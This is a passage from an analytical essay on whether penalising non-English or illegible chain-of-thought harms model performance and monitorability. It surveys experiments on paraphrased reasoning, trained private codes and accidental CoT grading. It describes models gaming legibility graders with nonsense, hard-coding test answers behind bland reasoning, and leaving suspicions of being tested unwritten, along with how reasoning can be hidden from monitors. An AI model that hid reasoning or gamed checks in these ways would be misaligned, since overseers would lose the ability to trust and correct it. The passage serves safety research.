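The earlier scores could therefore have risen with difficulty without any increase in gibberish, because models hesitate more on hard questions and, as Wang and colleagues found, also mix languages more. The truncation experiment may also have cut some chains at a coherent passage in Chinese, or just as the model was correcting a mistake. Removing such text should lower accuracy, but that wouldn't show whether gibberish such as "disclaim disclaim vantage" is useful.

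### Training on rewritten reasoning

The effects of cutting strange text are easier to interpret if the model has been trained on edited text. One way to do this is to collect chains of thought, edit out the strange parts, and train a model to produce the edited versions followed by the original answers. A second model is trained on the unedited versions. If the strange text didn't help the model reach its answers, the two should perform about equally well.

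Biddulph suggested a version of this under Jose's post, with a further variation in which dots replace the illegible tokens. Different edits test different explanations:

| Edit to the strange text | What a loss of accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The text helped, through its content or by giving the model more computation |
| Replace it with the same number of dots | The content mattered, since the model still gets the extra passes |
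| Rewrite it in plain English | The rewriting lost something the model needed |

If deleting the strange text lowers accuracy but replacing it with dots doesn't, the text probably helped by giving the model more computation. If dots lower accuracy but a plain English translation doesn't, the text carried meaning that the model could have expressed normally. A model that needed a private language should do worse even with a good translation.

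In 2025, Fabien Roger ran this kind of test on reasoning that was already in plain English, and reported it in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*. The concern was that the reasoning might contain a hidden code. For example, a model might store information in its choice between a numbered and a bulleted list and use it later. Randomly rewording the text should destroy such a code.

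Roger took 10,000 correct maths solutions, with their reasoning, from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the reasoning. The paraphraser followed rules that standardised the style, and Roger discarded cases where the length changed by more than 25%. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two models' accuracy on MATH was very close, so the original wording doesn't seem to have hidden much of the reasoning.

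How much it could have hidden depends on how thoroughly the paraphrasing destroyed the code. If paraphrasing breaks a fraction $f$ of the code and accuracy falls by $g$, then the whole code was worth roughly

$$\frac{g}{f}$$

Roger was confident that paraphrasing would break at least a fifth of any such code, and so estimated that the code added no more than about 7 percentage points of accuracy. These figures imply a measured loss from paraphrasing of about 1.4 points. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Roger noted that the estimate is rough, because the last part of a chain of thought may add much less accuracy than the first.

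The paraphrases also introduced errors. In one example, the original model gets the right answer and writes "let me double-check this computation", which the paraphrase turns into "This is wrong." The model trained on the paraphrases then picked up the habit of calling correct work wrong. It stayed accurate, but a worse paraphraser could do damage that is easily mistaken for the loss of a private language.

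Roger ran two control experiments with a weaker base model. In the first, Roger trained the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It performed poorly, so extra computation could not replace the reasoning. In the second, Roger deleted words at random from the training text. Deleting 5% of them slightly reduced performance and deleting 20% reduced it much more, whether the text was original or paraphrased. Deleting text can therefore do harm even when nobody suspects a private language, because damaged text is hard to learn from.

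### Confounds in the stronger design

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that small models trained on human-written reasoning did better when it was first paraphrased to be closer to what the models themselves would write. A plain rewrite of strange reasoning might similarly be easier for the student to learn, and this could hide a loss of information.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes rewriting reasoning so that people can still use it but other models have trouble learning from it. One step removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". A legibility editor might well remove the same words, and a drop in the student model's accuracy would then be weak evidence that the reasoning had been in a private language.

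The natural control is to apply the same rewriting to readable reasoning from the same model:

$$\text{effect of strange text}=(A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{edit}})_{\text{strange}}-(A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{edit}})_{\text{readable}}$$

If accuracy is 5 points lower for students trained on edited text than for those trained on the original when the reasoning is strange, and 2 points lower when it is readable, about 3 points of the drop are due to the strange text. The strange and readable sets should cover questions of similar difficulty, because strange reasoning is more common on hard ones.

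The result also depends on which model is the student. Roger trained a base model, which would have to learn any private language from the examples. If it couldn't, it would do badly on the original strange text, and the edited text would look just as good. Biddulph's version trains the model that wrote the reasoning, which can already use any code the reasoning contains. That seems better for detecting a private language, although a short fine-tuning run might only partly change how the model reasons.

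A paraphrasing test can detect a code when there is one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a model trained to encode its reasoning, and a measure based on paraphrasing flagged this model under every setting tried. The code was artificial, so a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be harder to find.

Even a perfectly controlled experiment of this design would not measure the performance tax, because the plain versions start from solutions that the original model has already found. A model trained under a language penalty has to find its own solutions while writing plainly, and Roger points out that a code might help a model learn even if the model no longer needs it afterwards. If performance did not drop after rewriting, that would show that plain language is enough for the reasoning, but a penalty could still slow down the training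 that produces it.

### Two predictions

Roger gave a 90% chance that removing the illegible parts of the reasoning and training on the rest would lower performance by no more than 3% for any of the models in Jose's study. He guessed that more careful removal could bring the drop below 1%. Jose expected a drop of more than 3%, though a smaller one than truncation had produced.

These predictions could both be right, with a small loss for QwQ and a larger one for o3. Jose's prediction applied to reasoning at least as illegible as o3's usually is, while R1 and QwQ, by Jose's estimate, wrote fairly legible reasoning about half the time.

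The 3% threshold would also be difficult to test. Jose cites a loss of 3–4% from paraphrasing in Roger's experiment, where the text was already readable. The main result was closer to 1 point, so Jose may have meant a variant that paraphrased the text in chunks and did slightly worse. With 1,500 answers, each accuracy score had a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing four such scores, as in the formula above, would give a standard error of about 2 points if they were independent, so a true effect of 3 points could easily be missed. Testing the students on the same questions would help, but the researchers would also want to repeat the fine-tuning several times.

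Jose wanted to test the effect of removing or rewriting the strange text but never did, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment on naturally illegible reasoning since. In April 2026, lbernick still considered it an open question whether models rely on such text to reach their answers. Suitable reasoning is hard to find. OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, R1's reasoning is legible when the model is served properly, and R1-Zero is no longer available through an API. That leaves QwQ, whose strange text is often just Chinese.

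### Reasoning that people find hard to read

In a related experiment, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the reasoning that people find easiest to read is also the best to train on. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about which events happened at the same time. The models learned from one of four kinds of reasoning: R1's own, a summary of it, an explanation of R1's answer written afterwards, or a short correct derivation produced by a program. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

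Training on R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The program's derivations were among the worst to train on. Bhambri and colleagues then asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, 25 for each kind. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether people could follow each step without confusion, while the program's derivations scored 4.84. R1's reasoning also got the lowest ratings on the other readability questions, and people found it the most mentally demanding.

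Bhambri and colleagues concluded that developers should stop expecting reasoning to be both useful to the model and easy for people to read. But the four kinds of reasoning they compared differ in much more than readability, so the result may not show that legibility itself makes reasoning much less useful. The summaries and the program's derivations were easier to read, but they also covered less. The summaries had to be under 100 words, and the derivations did little more than pick out the relevant facts. R1's reasoning was longer and presumably included its checks and false starts, which a student might need to imitate.

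R1's reasoning also wasn't illegible in the way a private language would be. A score of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, and people can find a text tiring because it is long and repetitive. Isolating legibility would require a plain rewrite of R1's reasoning that kept every step and stayed about as long, as Roger's paraphrases did. That kind of rewriting made little difference in Roger's experiment, where both versions were readable.

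The content of the training text can also matter little. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained on reasoning unrelated to the problem kept much of the benefit of training on valid reasoning, although general pretrained language models lost noticeably more of it. On such a task, deleting strange text might make no difference because the student wasn't relying on any of the reasoning. An experiment on illegible reasoning should therefore use problems on which a student trained without reasoning does much worse, as it did on MATH.

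## Attempts to train useful illegible reasoning on purpose

If a private language helps a model, it should be possible to train a model to develop one. Several groups have tried, either by rewarding a model for writing reasoning that is hard to read or by training it under pressures that might lead it to invent a code.

These attempts do the opposite of a language penalty by rewarding a model for finding a useful private language. Apart from any disruption to training, a penalty can only reduce performance by removing something useful the model would otherwise have learned. If a model doesn't find a useful private language even when rewarded for looking, training for correct answers alone probably won't produce one either, and a penalty would have little to remove. If a model does find one, but it works only as well as plain English, a penalty would still barely reduce performance.

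### Rewarding a model for being hard to read

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* is the most direct attempt. It penalises readable reasoning, which is the reverse of penalising non-human language. The author trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, and told it in the prompt that its reasoning could be weird and didn't have to look like mathematics.

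Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each chain of thought on its mathematical content, language quality and how easy it was to interpret. These grades gave an illegibility rating $\ell$ from 0 to 1. A worked solution with its vowels removed ("Tw slv x² − 5x + 6 = 0, I'l fctr t") got 0.41, and so did a readable sentence about the weather that contained no maths. The rating therefore measures how far a text is from readable mathematics, not just how unreadable it is.

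With $a$ again standing for correctness (1 or 0), and leaving aside a check on the format, runs A and B used the reward

$$r=0.5+\ell\,(1+a)$$

Run C used the same reward but paid nothing unless $\ell$ was above 0.5. Run D paid $a\,(0.5+\ell)$. The extreme cases show how differently these treat a wrong answer:

| Attempt | Runs A and B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, fully readable | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
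| Wrong, fully readable | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, fully illegible | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fully illegible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In runs A, B and C, a right answer earned extra credit only to the extent that the reasoning was hard to read.

Run A used a weak grader that rated the whole text. The model learned to fool it by writing a long stretch of nonsense ("endurance endogamy endorance endeavor") and then solving the problem in plain English. A stronger grader prevented this by picking out the lines that looked most like ordinary maths and rating only those.

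In run B, which used the stronger grader, the model wrote much the same useless text for every problem, with phrases like "We using the have". Its accuracy rose slowly but stayed close to that of a model trained to answer without any reasoning. The run lasted roughly 4,000 steps, ten times as long as the model had needed to fool the weak grader, but accuracy never came near what readable reasoning achieved in very short runs. Accuracy was measured on the training problems, which the model had seen dozens of times, so memorisation would if anything have raised the long run's score.

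Run C also ended in word salad. In run D the reasoning stayed readable, but the model repeated its last line until it ran out of space, which raised the weak grader's rating.

These failures may be better evidence of where the model got stuck than of whether a useful code exists. A model writing word salad in run B already earned up to 1.5 of a possible 2.5 for wrong answers, and small random changes to word salad are unlikely to turn it into a working calculation. The run also began from an early checkpoint of run C, which had presumably already moved away from readable text. A private language would more plausibly develop gradually from readable reasoning, with the answers staying right throughout. Run D allowed for that, but it used the weak grader, and the model found repetition first. Combining run D's reward with the stronger grader would have been a better test, but the author doesn't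 report such a run.

### Noise, distance and token budgets

In January 2026, participants in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, posted *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. They trained two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems under conditions that might produce strange language as a side effect, but didn't reward illegibility directly.

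One such condition was a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature $T$, each token's probability changes to

$$p'(t)\propto p(t)^{1/T}$$

At the highest temperature, 1.5, a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only about 460 times less likely. Because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, the model then often produces nonsense. The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less predictable.

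On GSM8K's school maths problems, the combination produced several runs in which accuracy held steady or rose while the reasoning filled up with odd tokens. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or dropping the bonus left few or no odd tokens. In one transcript, the model works out how many weeks someone must babysit to afford a phone. Korean and Thai characters and scraps of code such as "ColumnStyles" interrupt the sentences, but every step of the calculation is present: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 / $80 = 7.

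A longer run used about 64,000 problems from a larger collection, Big-Math. The model still wrote some nonsense when the team tested it at the normal temperature of 1, so it had learned the habit. For example, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting." The nonsense replaced an opening like "Next, I", and the sum that follows is correct.

A few tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", kept appearing in runs with different random seeds. This may be because similar runs from the same starting model fall back on the same tokens when pushed away from their usual output, rather than because the runs share a vocabulary. The team judged the nonsense useless after reading transcripts, and suggested retraining on edited reasoning as a more rigorous test. Their judgement is fairly convincing for problems this simple, because the whole calculation is visible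 in ordinary language.

The team next gave GRPO's KL penalty a negative weight, which rewards the model for moving away from a reference model instead of penalising it. They tried weights from −0.1 to 0.1. With negative weights, the model often solved the problem in normal English and then added hundreds of tokens of junk such as "!$ !$ !$", which made its output different without changing the part that earned the reward for correctness. At a low temperature of 0.3, even a weight of −0.05 often left the reasoning fully readable.

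When the team asked the model what its strange tokens meant, the model restated the solution instead of explaining them. This is weak evidence that the tokens weren't a code, since a model might use a code without being able to describe it.

Token budgets looked more likely to produce something useful, because a model that has to be brief has a reason to invent shorthand. The team rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model with

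$$r=a-0.002\,|n-b|$$

where $n$ is the length of the response in tokens and $b$ is the budget. Missing the budget by 500 tokens cancels out a right answer.

In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model learned to use about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and still got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped calculating and learned to hit 50 tokens exactly. Asked how far A beats B in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, it wrote that the speeds "are known" and answered 14 metres. The right answer is 56. "B takes 25 s, so 8 m/s. 7 × 8 = 56" would have fitted within the budget, so short notes in ordinary language would have been enough here, without a private language, but the model didn't learn to write them.

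A gentler version ignored misses of up to 50 tokens and lowered the budgets gradually. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent, and the model tended to plan in its chain of thought and do the calculations in the visible answer. The 33-point fall is an effect of brevity and doesn't show how much a language penalty would reduce accuracy.

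A reply under the post describes strange language that arose from pressure to write more rather than less. The commenter was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events, and its reasoning kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. Rewarding the model for staying within 200 tokens of 1,000 led to passages like "Sony often pushes backward while Nintendo more often leans forward." A range of 600 ± 400 tokens produced normal text, while a target of around 1,600 produced complete nonsense. Another commenter attributed this to padding. The first commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that forcing a model to reason at greater length than is useful can also damage its language.

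### Length pressure on ordinary sentences

Length pressure worked more cleanly in an experiment on ordinary prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) observed that recent models' replies have become tiring to read. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine frontier and near-frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and counted constructions that earlier research has linked to slower reading, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and clauses that leave out "that".

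To test whether the models used difficult constructions where easier wordings would do, Clark and colleagues machine-translated the replies into Japanese and back. The originals generally had more of these constructions than the translations, especially rare word combinations. Translation makes anyone's style plainer, so some of this difference would appear with any distinctive writer. But the older Llama models' replies changed much less, and within the Olmo family the effect grew from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model. The trend isn't consistent, since Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty.

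Their suggested cause is that training for maths and code rewards packing information into few tokens, with no reader to please. They couldn't retrain frontier models to check this, so they tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each sentence had two acceptable forms, usually differing by one token:

| Shorter | Longer |
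|---|---|
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong |
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote |
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife |

A fourth pair, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", served as a control because both phrases were equally long. The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence, minus $\lambda$ for every token. Clark and colleagues ran 24 versions of 500 steps each, varying $\lambda$ and whether there was a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.04$.

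Without the KL penalty, every positive $\lambda$ led the model to omit "that" over 98% of the time in both trained constructions where it is optional. The model still succeeded at the task because either form counted as correct. People vary their choice with context, for example by including "that" more often when what follows is hard to predict.

The habit spread to similar phrases the model hadn't trained on, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". It spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house", and only without the KL penalty.

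Clark and colleagues also derive how far a length penalty should move the wording if training runs to its optimum. For two equally correct sentences that differ by $\Delta$ tokens,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose the original model chose the long and short forms equally often, and the short form is one token shorter. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=0.04$, the short form's share rises to 56%. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the same $\beta$, it rises to 92%. With $\beta=0.001$, the weight DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, even $\lambda=0.01$ would multiply the odds of the short form by about 22,000. A developer who adds a tiny length penalty and barely restrains drift from the original model could therefore end up with very compressed prose.

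Standard GRPO could make the effect even stronger, because its division by the standard deviation magnifies a one-token difference, just as it magnifies a small language reward. Clark and colleagues left out that division to avoid this.

In the runs with neither penalty, the final preference for the shorter form ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. A model's wording can evidently change a lot even when no wording has an advantage, so a change in its language isn't in itself evidence that the new language helps.

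All of this concerns mild compression in readable sentences, and in visible output rather than hidden reasoning. "Knew the answer was wrong" is much less compressed than Mythos 5's card-game shorthand. The model also already dropped "that" some of the time, so GRPO had examples to reinforce, whereas a shorthand for arithmetic would need many changes to work together. Still, the experiment shows how a language penalty could reduce efficiency without lowering accuracy. A reward for putting "that" back would make each sentence a token longer and leave the answers just as correct.

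### A code that worked, with help

The best counterexample to these failures comes from IBM. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write up to 128 of them in place of a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning alone didn't work, so they gave the tokens a use before applying it.

In the first stage, Ramji and colleagues trained the model on sequences containing a question, a worked solution in English, a string of the new tokens and then the answer. The new tokens could draw on the English solution, but the answer could draw only on the question and the new tokens, so anything useful in the English had to pass through the new tokens. In the second stage, they trained the model to write the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both stages, they applied GRPO.

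The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the visible answer.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 23.3 | 3,981 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 85.8 | 394 | 18.9 | 2,745 |
| English reasoning, then RL | 92.6 | 1,671 | 25.6 | 9,343 |
| New tokens, RL only | 82.0 | 118 | 18.9 | 2,849 |
| New tokens, guided start, then RL | 90.8 | 144 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

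On MATH-500, the code came within 2 points of the accuracy of English reasoning while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, which we wouldn't expect if they only gave the model extra computation. However, some of the drop might be because a shuffled string is unfamiliar to the model.

The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens could belong to the code. The model then wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, which presumably included much of its working.

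A model of this size can therefore reason usefully in a language that people can't read. But the language didn't beat English at maths, so a penalty that ruled it out would have made the model use more tokens without lowering its accuracy. The extra tokens could still matter commercially, because a developer who gave up such a code would pay for more than ten times as many tokens to gain 1.8 points on MATH-500.

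The model also needed English reasoning to arrive at the code, rather than finding it through trial and error. Natural drift may start more easily, because a word like "watchers" already means something before training changes its meaning, while IBM's tokens began as random numbers.

### Larger models and longer training

One commenter on the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment predicted that a model would need to be one to three orders of magnitude larger, or between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, to develop a useful illegible code. But IBM's method also worked on a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher on MATH-500 with the new tokens (74.4%) than with English reasoning (73.8%). Small models can apparently use a code once they have been guided to it, so extra size would have to help mainly with finding one. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported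 that QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, writes illegible reasoning without any reward for it, but much of that may just be Chinese.

Easy problems weaken the SPAR experiments more than the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment. A model that can already solve school word problems in a few plain sentences has little to gain from a better language. On MATH, reasoning made a large difference to the small Qwen model's accuracy, so a working code would have helped.

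The SPAR runs were also short. The one that produced the babysitting transcript lasted 234 steps. The team accepts that a model might learn to use its nonsense tokens over a longer run. A commenter expects this to happen by default with enough training, because the gibberish is already there and using it occasionally should earn at least as much reward as always ignoring it. On this view, experiments will seem to contradict one another because they test models at different stages of training. Some models will ignore their gibberish, some will use it but do equally well with plain text in its place, and some will do worse without it.

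The 4,000-step Qwen run doesn't support this prediction, because its small advantage over answering without reasoning never grew. But its gibberish was almost identical for every problem, so the model had little variation to learn from.

Even if the commenter is right, penalising gibberish would not necessarily reduce performance, because a model can learn to use its gibberish without needing it.

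## Whether a language penalty keeps reasoning informative

A language penalty that leaves performance intact is still not worth using if the reasoning no longer shows what the model is doing. The reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour only if it is both in plain language and contains the relevant facts.

### Readable but uninformative

Suppose a model has to write a function and can see two of the tests its code must pass. It writes, "The function should check its input and return the correct value. I'll keep the code simple and cover the edge cases." Its code then returns 7 for the input in the first test, 12 for the input in the second, and nothing for any other input. The reasoning is in correct English, but it would fit an honest solution equally well, so a monitor can't tell from it that the model hard-coded the answers.

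In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) produced something similar by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python exercises. They rewarded it for passing two visible tests and checked with a third, hidden test whether its solutions were general. Another language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage, the two qualities that Emmons and colleagues distinguish. The trained model scored only 0.8 for coverage but 4.0 for legibility, so a language penalty would have had nothing to correct.

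The low coverage needn't mean the model was hiding anything. Before this training, it solved 69.4% of the exercises with reasoning and 68.4% without, so it had little need to work them out in writing.

Frontier models also omit things from readable reasoning. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that in about 29% of transcripts it suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

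There is a limit to how much a model can leave out of its reasoning text, though. Anthropic argues in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview that a model can't use the text to reason step by step about information the text omits. It has to do that thinking inside single passes through the network, which allows much less sophisticated reasoning. A model can easily leave a suspicion unwritten, but it is much harder for it to work out a long plan without writing it down.

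This argument fails if the text contains a private language, because the missing information might then be there in a form people can't read. Anthropic tested for this by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. A language penalty that prevented private languages would make the argument safer to rely on, which is probably the best reason for accepting worse performance.

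Anwar and colleagues put the distinction between form and content into mathematics. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the chain of thought and $B$ the fact a monitor wants to know, such as whether the code cheats. If $\delta$ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the question, then

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(B;z\mid x)}$$

The mutual information $I(B;z\mid x)$ measures how much the reasoning $z$ reduces uncertainty about $B$ for someone who already knows the question $x$. If the model in the function example would have written the same sentences whether or not it was cheating, the mutual information is zero, and even an ideal monitor learns nothing about the cheating from reading them.

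A real monitor can fall short of an ideal one by misinterpreting the reasoning, or by interpreting it correctly but misjudging the behaviour. A language penalty can make the reasoning easier to interpret, but it can't add information that the reasoning lacks. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at reasoning in coded language. If they are right, a language penalty would improve monitoring only slightly for now, but would become more useful if private languages became common.

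### What different penalties respond to

DeepSeek's word-share reward and Mistral's language classifier score only which language the text is in. "I'll write a general solution" and "I'll hard-code the two answers" are both entirely English, so they get the same score. Training on that score therefore doesn't directly favour either sentence.

Scoring a chain of thought by the share of its words that are in English can still make the reasoning less informative. Adding 2,000 words of English padding to a chain with 700 English words and 300 Chinese ones raises its score from 0.7 to 0.9 without removing any Chinese. A model might also drop a step that it can express well only in Chinese, which would make the text easier to read but less complete.

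A legibility grader catches more unreadable reasoning than a word count does, but it has to read the content, so what the reasoning says may affect the score. Reasoning that admits doubt or a shortcut may look like bad reasoning, and graders do seem to have given QwQ lower scores for hesitant reasoning. If developers rewarded high scores, a model could learn to sound confident, and its monitors would lose a useful warning.

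Under GRPO, a small bias of this kind can have a large effect, just as a small language reward can. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem pass the tests, and the grader gives 0.9 to the 15 that look tidy and 0.8 to one that includes a note that the tests check very little. Training then discourages that attempt as strongly as if it had been the only one to fail the tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that strong direct pressure on the content of a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing while some of the misbehaviour continues. The experiment penalised the content of the reasoning, regardless of its language, so it is a much stronger warning about a legibility grader than about a word count.

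OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. It found that light pressure could improve performance and behaviour, but recommended extreme caution even then, because it is hard to measure when a model has begun to hide its intentions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why it helps to avoid rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says. Reinforcement learning normally rewards reasoning only for the answer it leads to, so the reasoning can contain things that would lose the model reward if they appeared in the answer. A language penalty based on a word count mostly preserves this freedom, but one based on a grader that reads the reasoning may not.

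Showing the grader short fragments in random order could reduce the risk, because it could then judge the wording without seeing the plan. But it would be worse at recognising sensible shorthand that the model had explained earlier.

### Pressure that begins with the answer

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that penalising bad behaviour in the answer can make the reasoning less revealing, even if the grader sees only the answer.

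Rewarding safe-looking answers can make a model's reasoning look safe too, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write such answers may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Second, the reasoning influences the answer, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that came before it, just as it reinforces a stray Chinese word in a correct attempt.

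The study proposes two mitigations, one for each route. In its experiment, they improved monitorability, task performance or both compared with regular training, without making either worse.

Spillover could also help keep reasoning readable. A model rewarded for plain answers might start to reason more plainly, which could give a developer some of the benefit of a language penalty without scoring the reasoning. This doesn't always happen, since Mythos 5 wrote dense card notation and returned to normal language just before replying.

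### Reasoning that reached graders by accident

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep reasoning hidden from graders during reinforcement learning, and both have sometimes failed. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which score responses by how good they seem. The error affected computer-use tasks, office work and a small set of science and maths environments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

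Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures. One occurred in Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. The other was a separate error that affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples.

Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. If each input independently had an 8% chance of containing reasoning, the probability of finding at least one that did would have been above 99.9%. For the 0.01% error, the probability would have been only about 1%. Redwood also suggests checking automatically by altering the reasoning, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes.

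OpenAI later found the same kind of mistake in its own training, using a detection system it had built. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small because seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and the model's score on a test of monitorability had stayed fairly constant.

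Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. But a rare effect could have gone unnoticed. If the model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only 15 of every million attempts. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one can contain a lot of training, so the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same.

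A developer would probably apply a language penalty to most or all of the reasoning, rather than to 1.5% or 8% of it, so a legibility grader with a slight bias against candour would have far more opportunity to change what the model writes. OpenAI's investigation also suggests that even the company that trained the model could find it hard to rule out such a change.

### Whether exposure made Claude readable

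Some people think the accidental exposure partly explains why Claude's reasoning is so readable. This is plausible because preference models tend to favour ordinary, well-written text.

Sceptics reply that the graders had no instructions to reward readable reasoning. They also point to o3, whose reasoning became more repetitive after OpenAI trained on it directly.

The timing also counts against exposure as the main explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already reasoned readably, and it came before Opus 4, the earliest case on Redwood's list. A better test would compare exposed kinds of task with unexposed ones, since exposure should have made reasoning more conventional on office work than on, say, programming.

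Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect shaped that text. On this view, the accidents are not the main cause. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so training on its answers probably affects both.

If Greenblatt is right, the same pressure may have made Claude's reasoning easier to read but less complete. Comparing companies only by how normal their models' reasoning seems would then give Claude too much credit.

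### Readable examples and filters

A developer can fine-tune the model on readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, instead of scoring its language during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this with R1. It is uncertain how much accuracy is lost by making the reasoning readable, because fine-tuning can reduce accuracy for unrelated reasons, as it seems to have done with Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning may later recover the lost accuracy, but it can also bring the strange language back.

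Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning works on habits the model has already formed, but the model may learn only to imitate the style of the examples. o3's safety training partly worked this way and seems to have added repetition. If the examples come from an earlier model, the new one may also learn to leave out what that model left out. Redwood Research thinks this may be a problem at OpenAI and could matter more than the accidental grading.

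Developers can also filter the examples before fine-tuning. Anthropic says it used filters with access to the reasoning to remove some transcripts from Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data, but does not report how this affected performance.

Filtering transcripts by content carries a similar risk to rewarding them by content. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts take a forbidden shortcut, and 80 of those admit it in the reasoning. A filter that removes the 80 cuts the share of shortcuts from 10% to about 2%, but the only shortcuts left for the model to train on are the 20 that go unadmitted. A filter that removed transcripts for containing too many foreign words would not single out those that admit the shortcut, unless they also tended to contain more foreign words.

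The choice of tasks for reinforcement learning may matter too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between how capable a model was and how monitorable its reasoning was. Training on instruction-following tasks made a small distilled R1 highly monitorable, but its performance fell substantially. Some of that drop may come from training on different tasks.

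If the aim is only to show users acceptable text, OpenAI suggests leaving the reasoning alone and having a second model summarise it. This avoids any pressure on the original reasoning but requires running another model. A summary wouldn't solve the problem of a private language, because the summariser would first have to interpret that language.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

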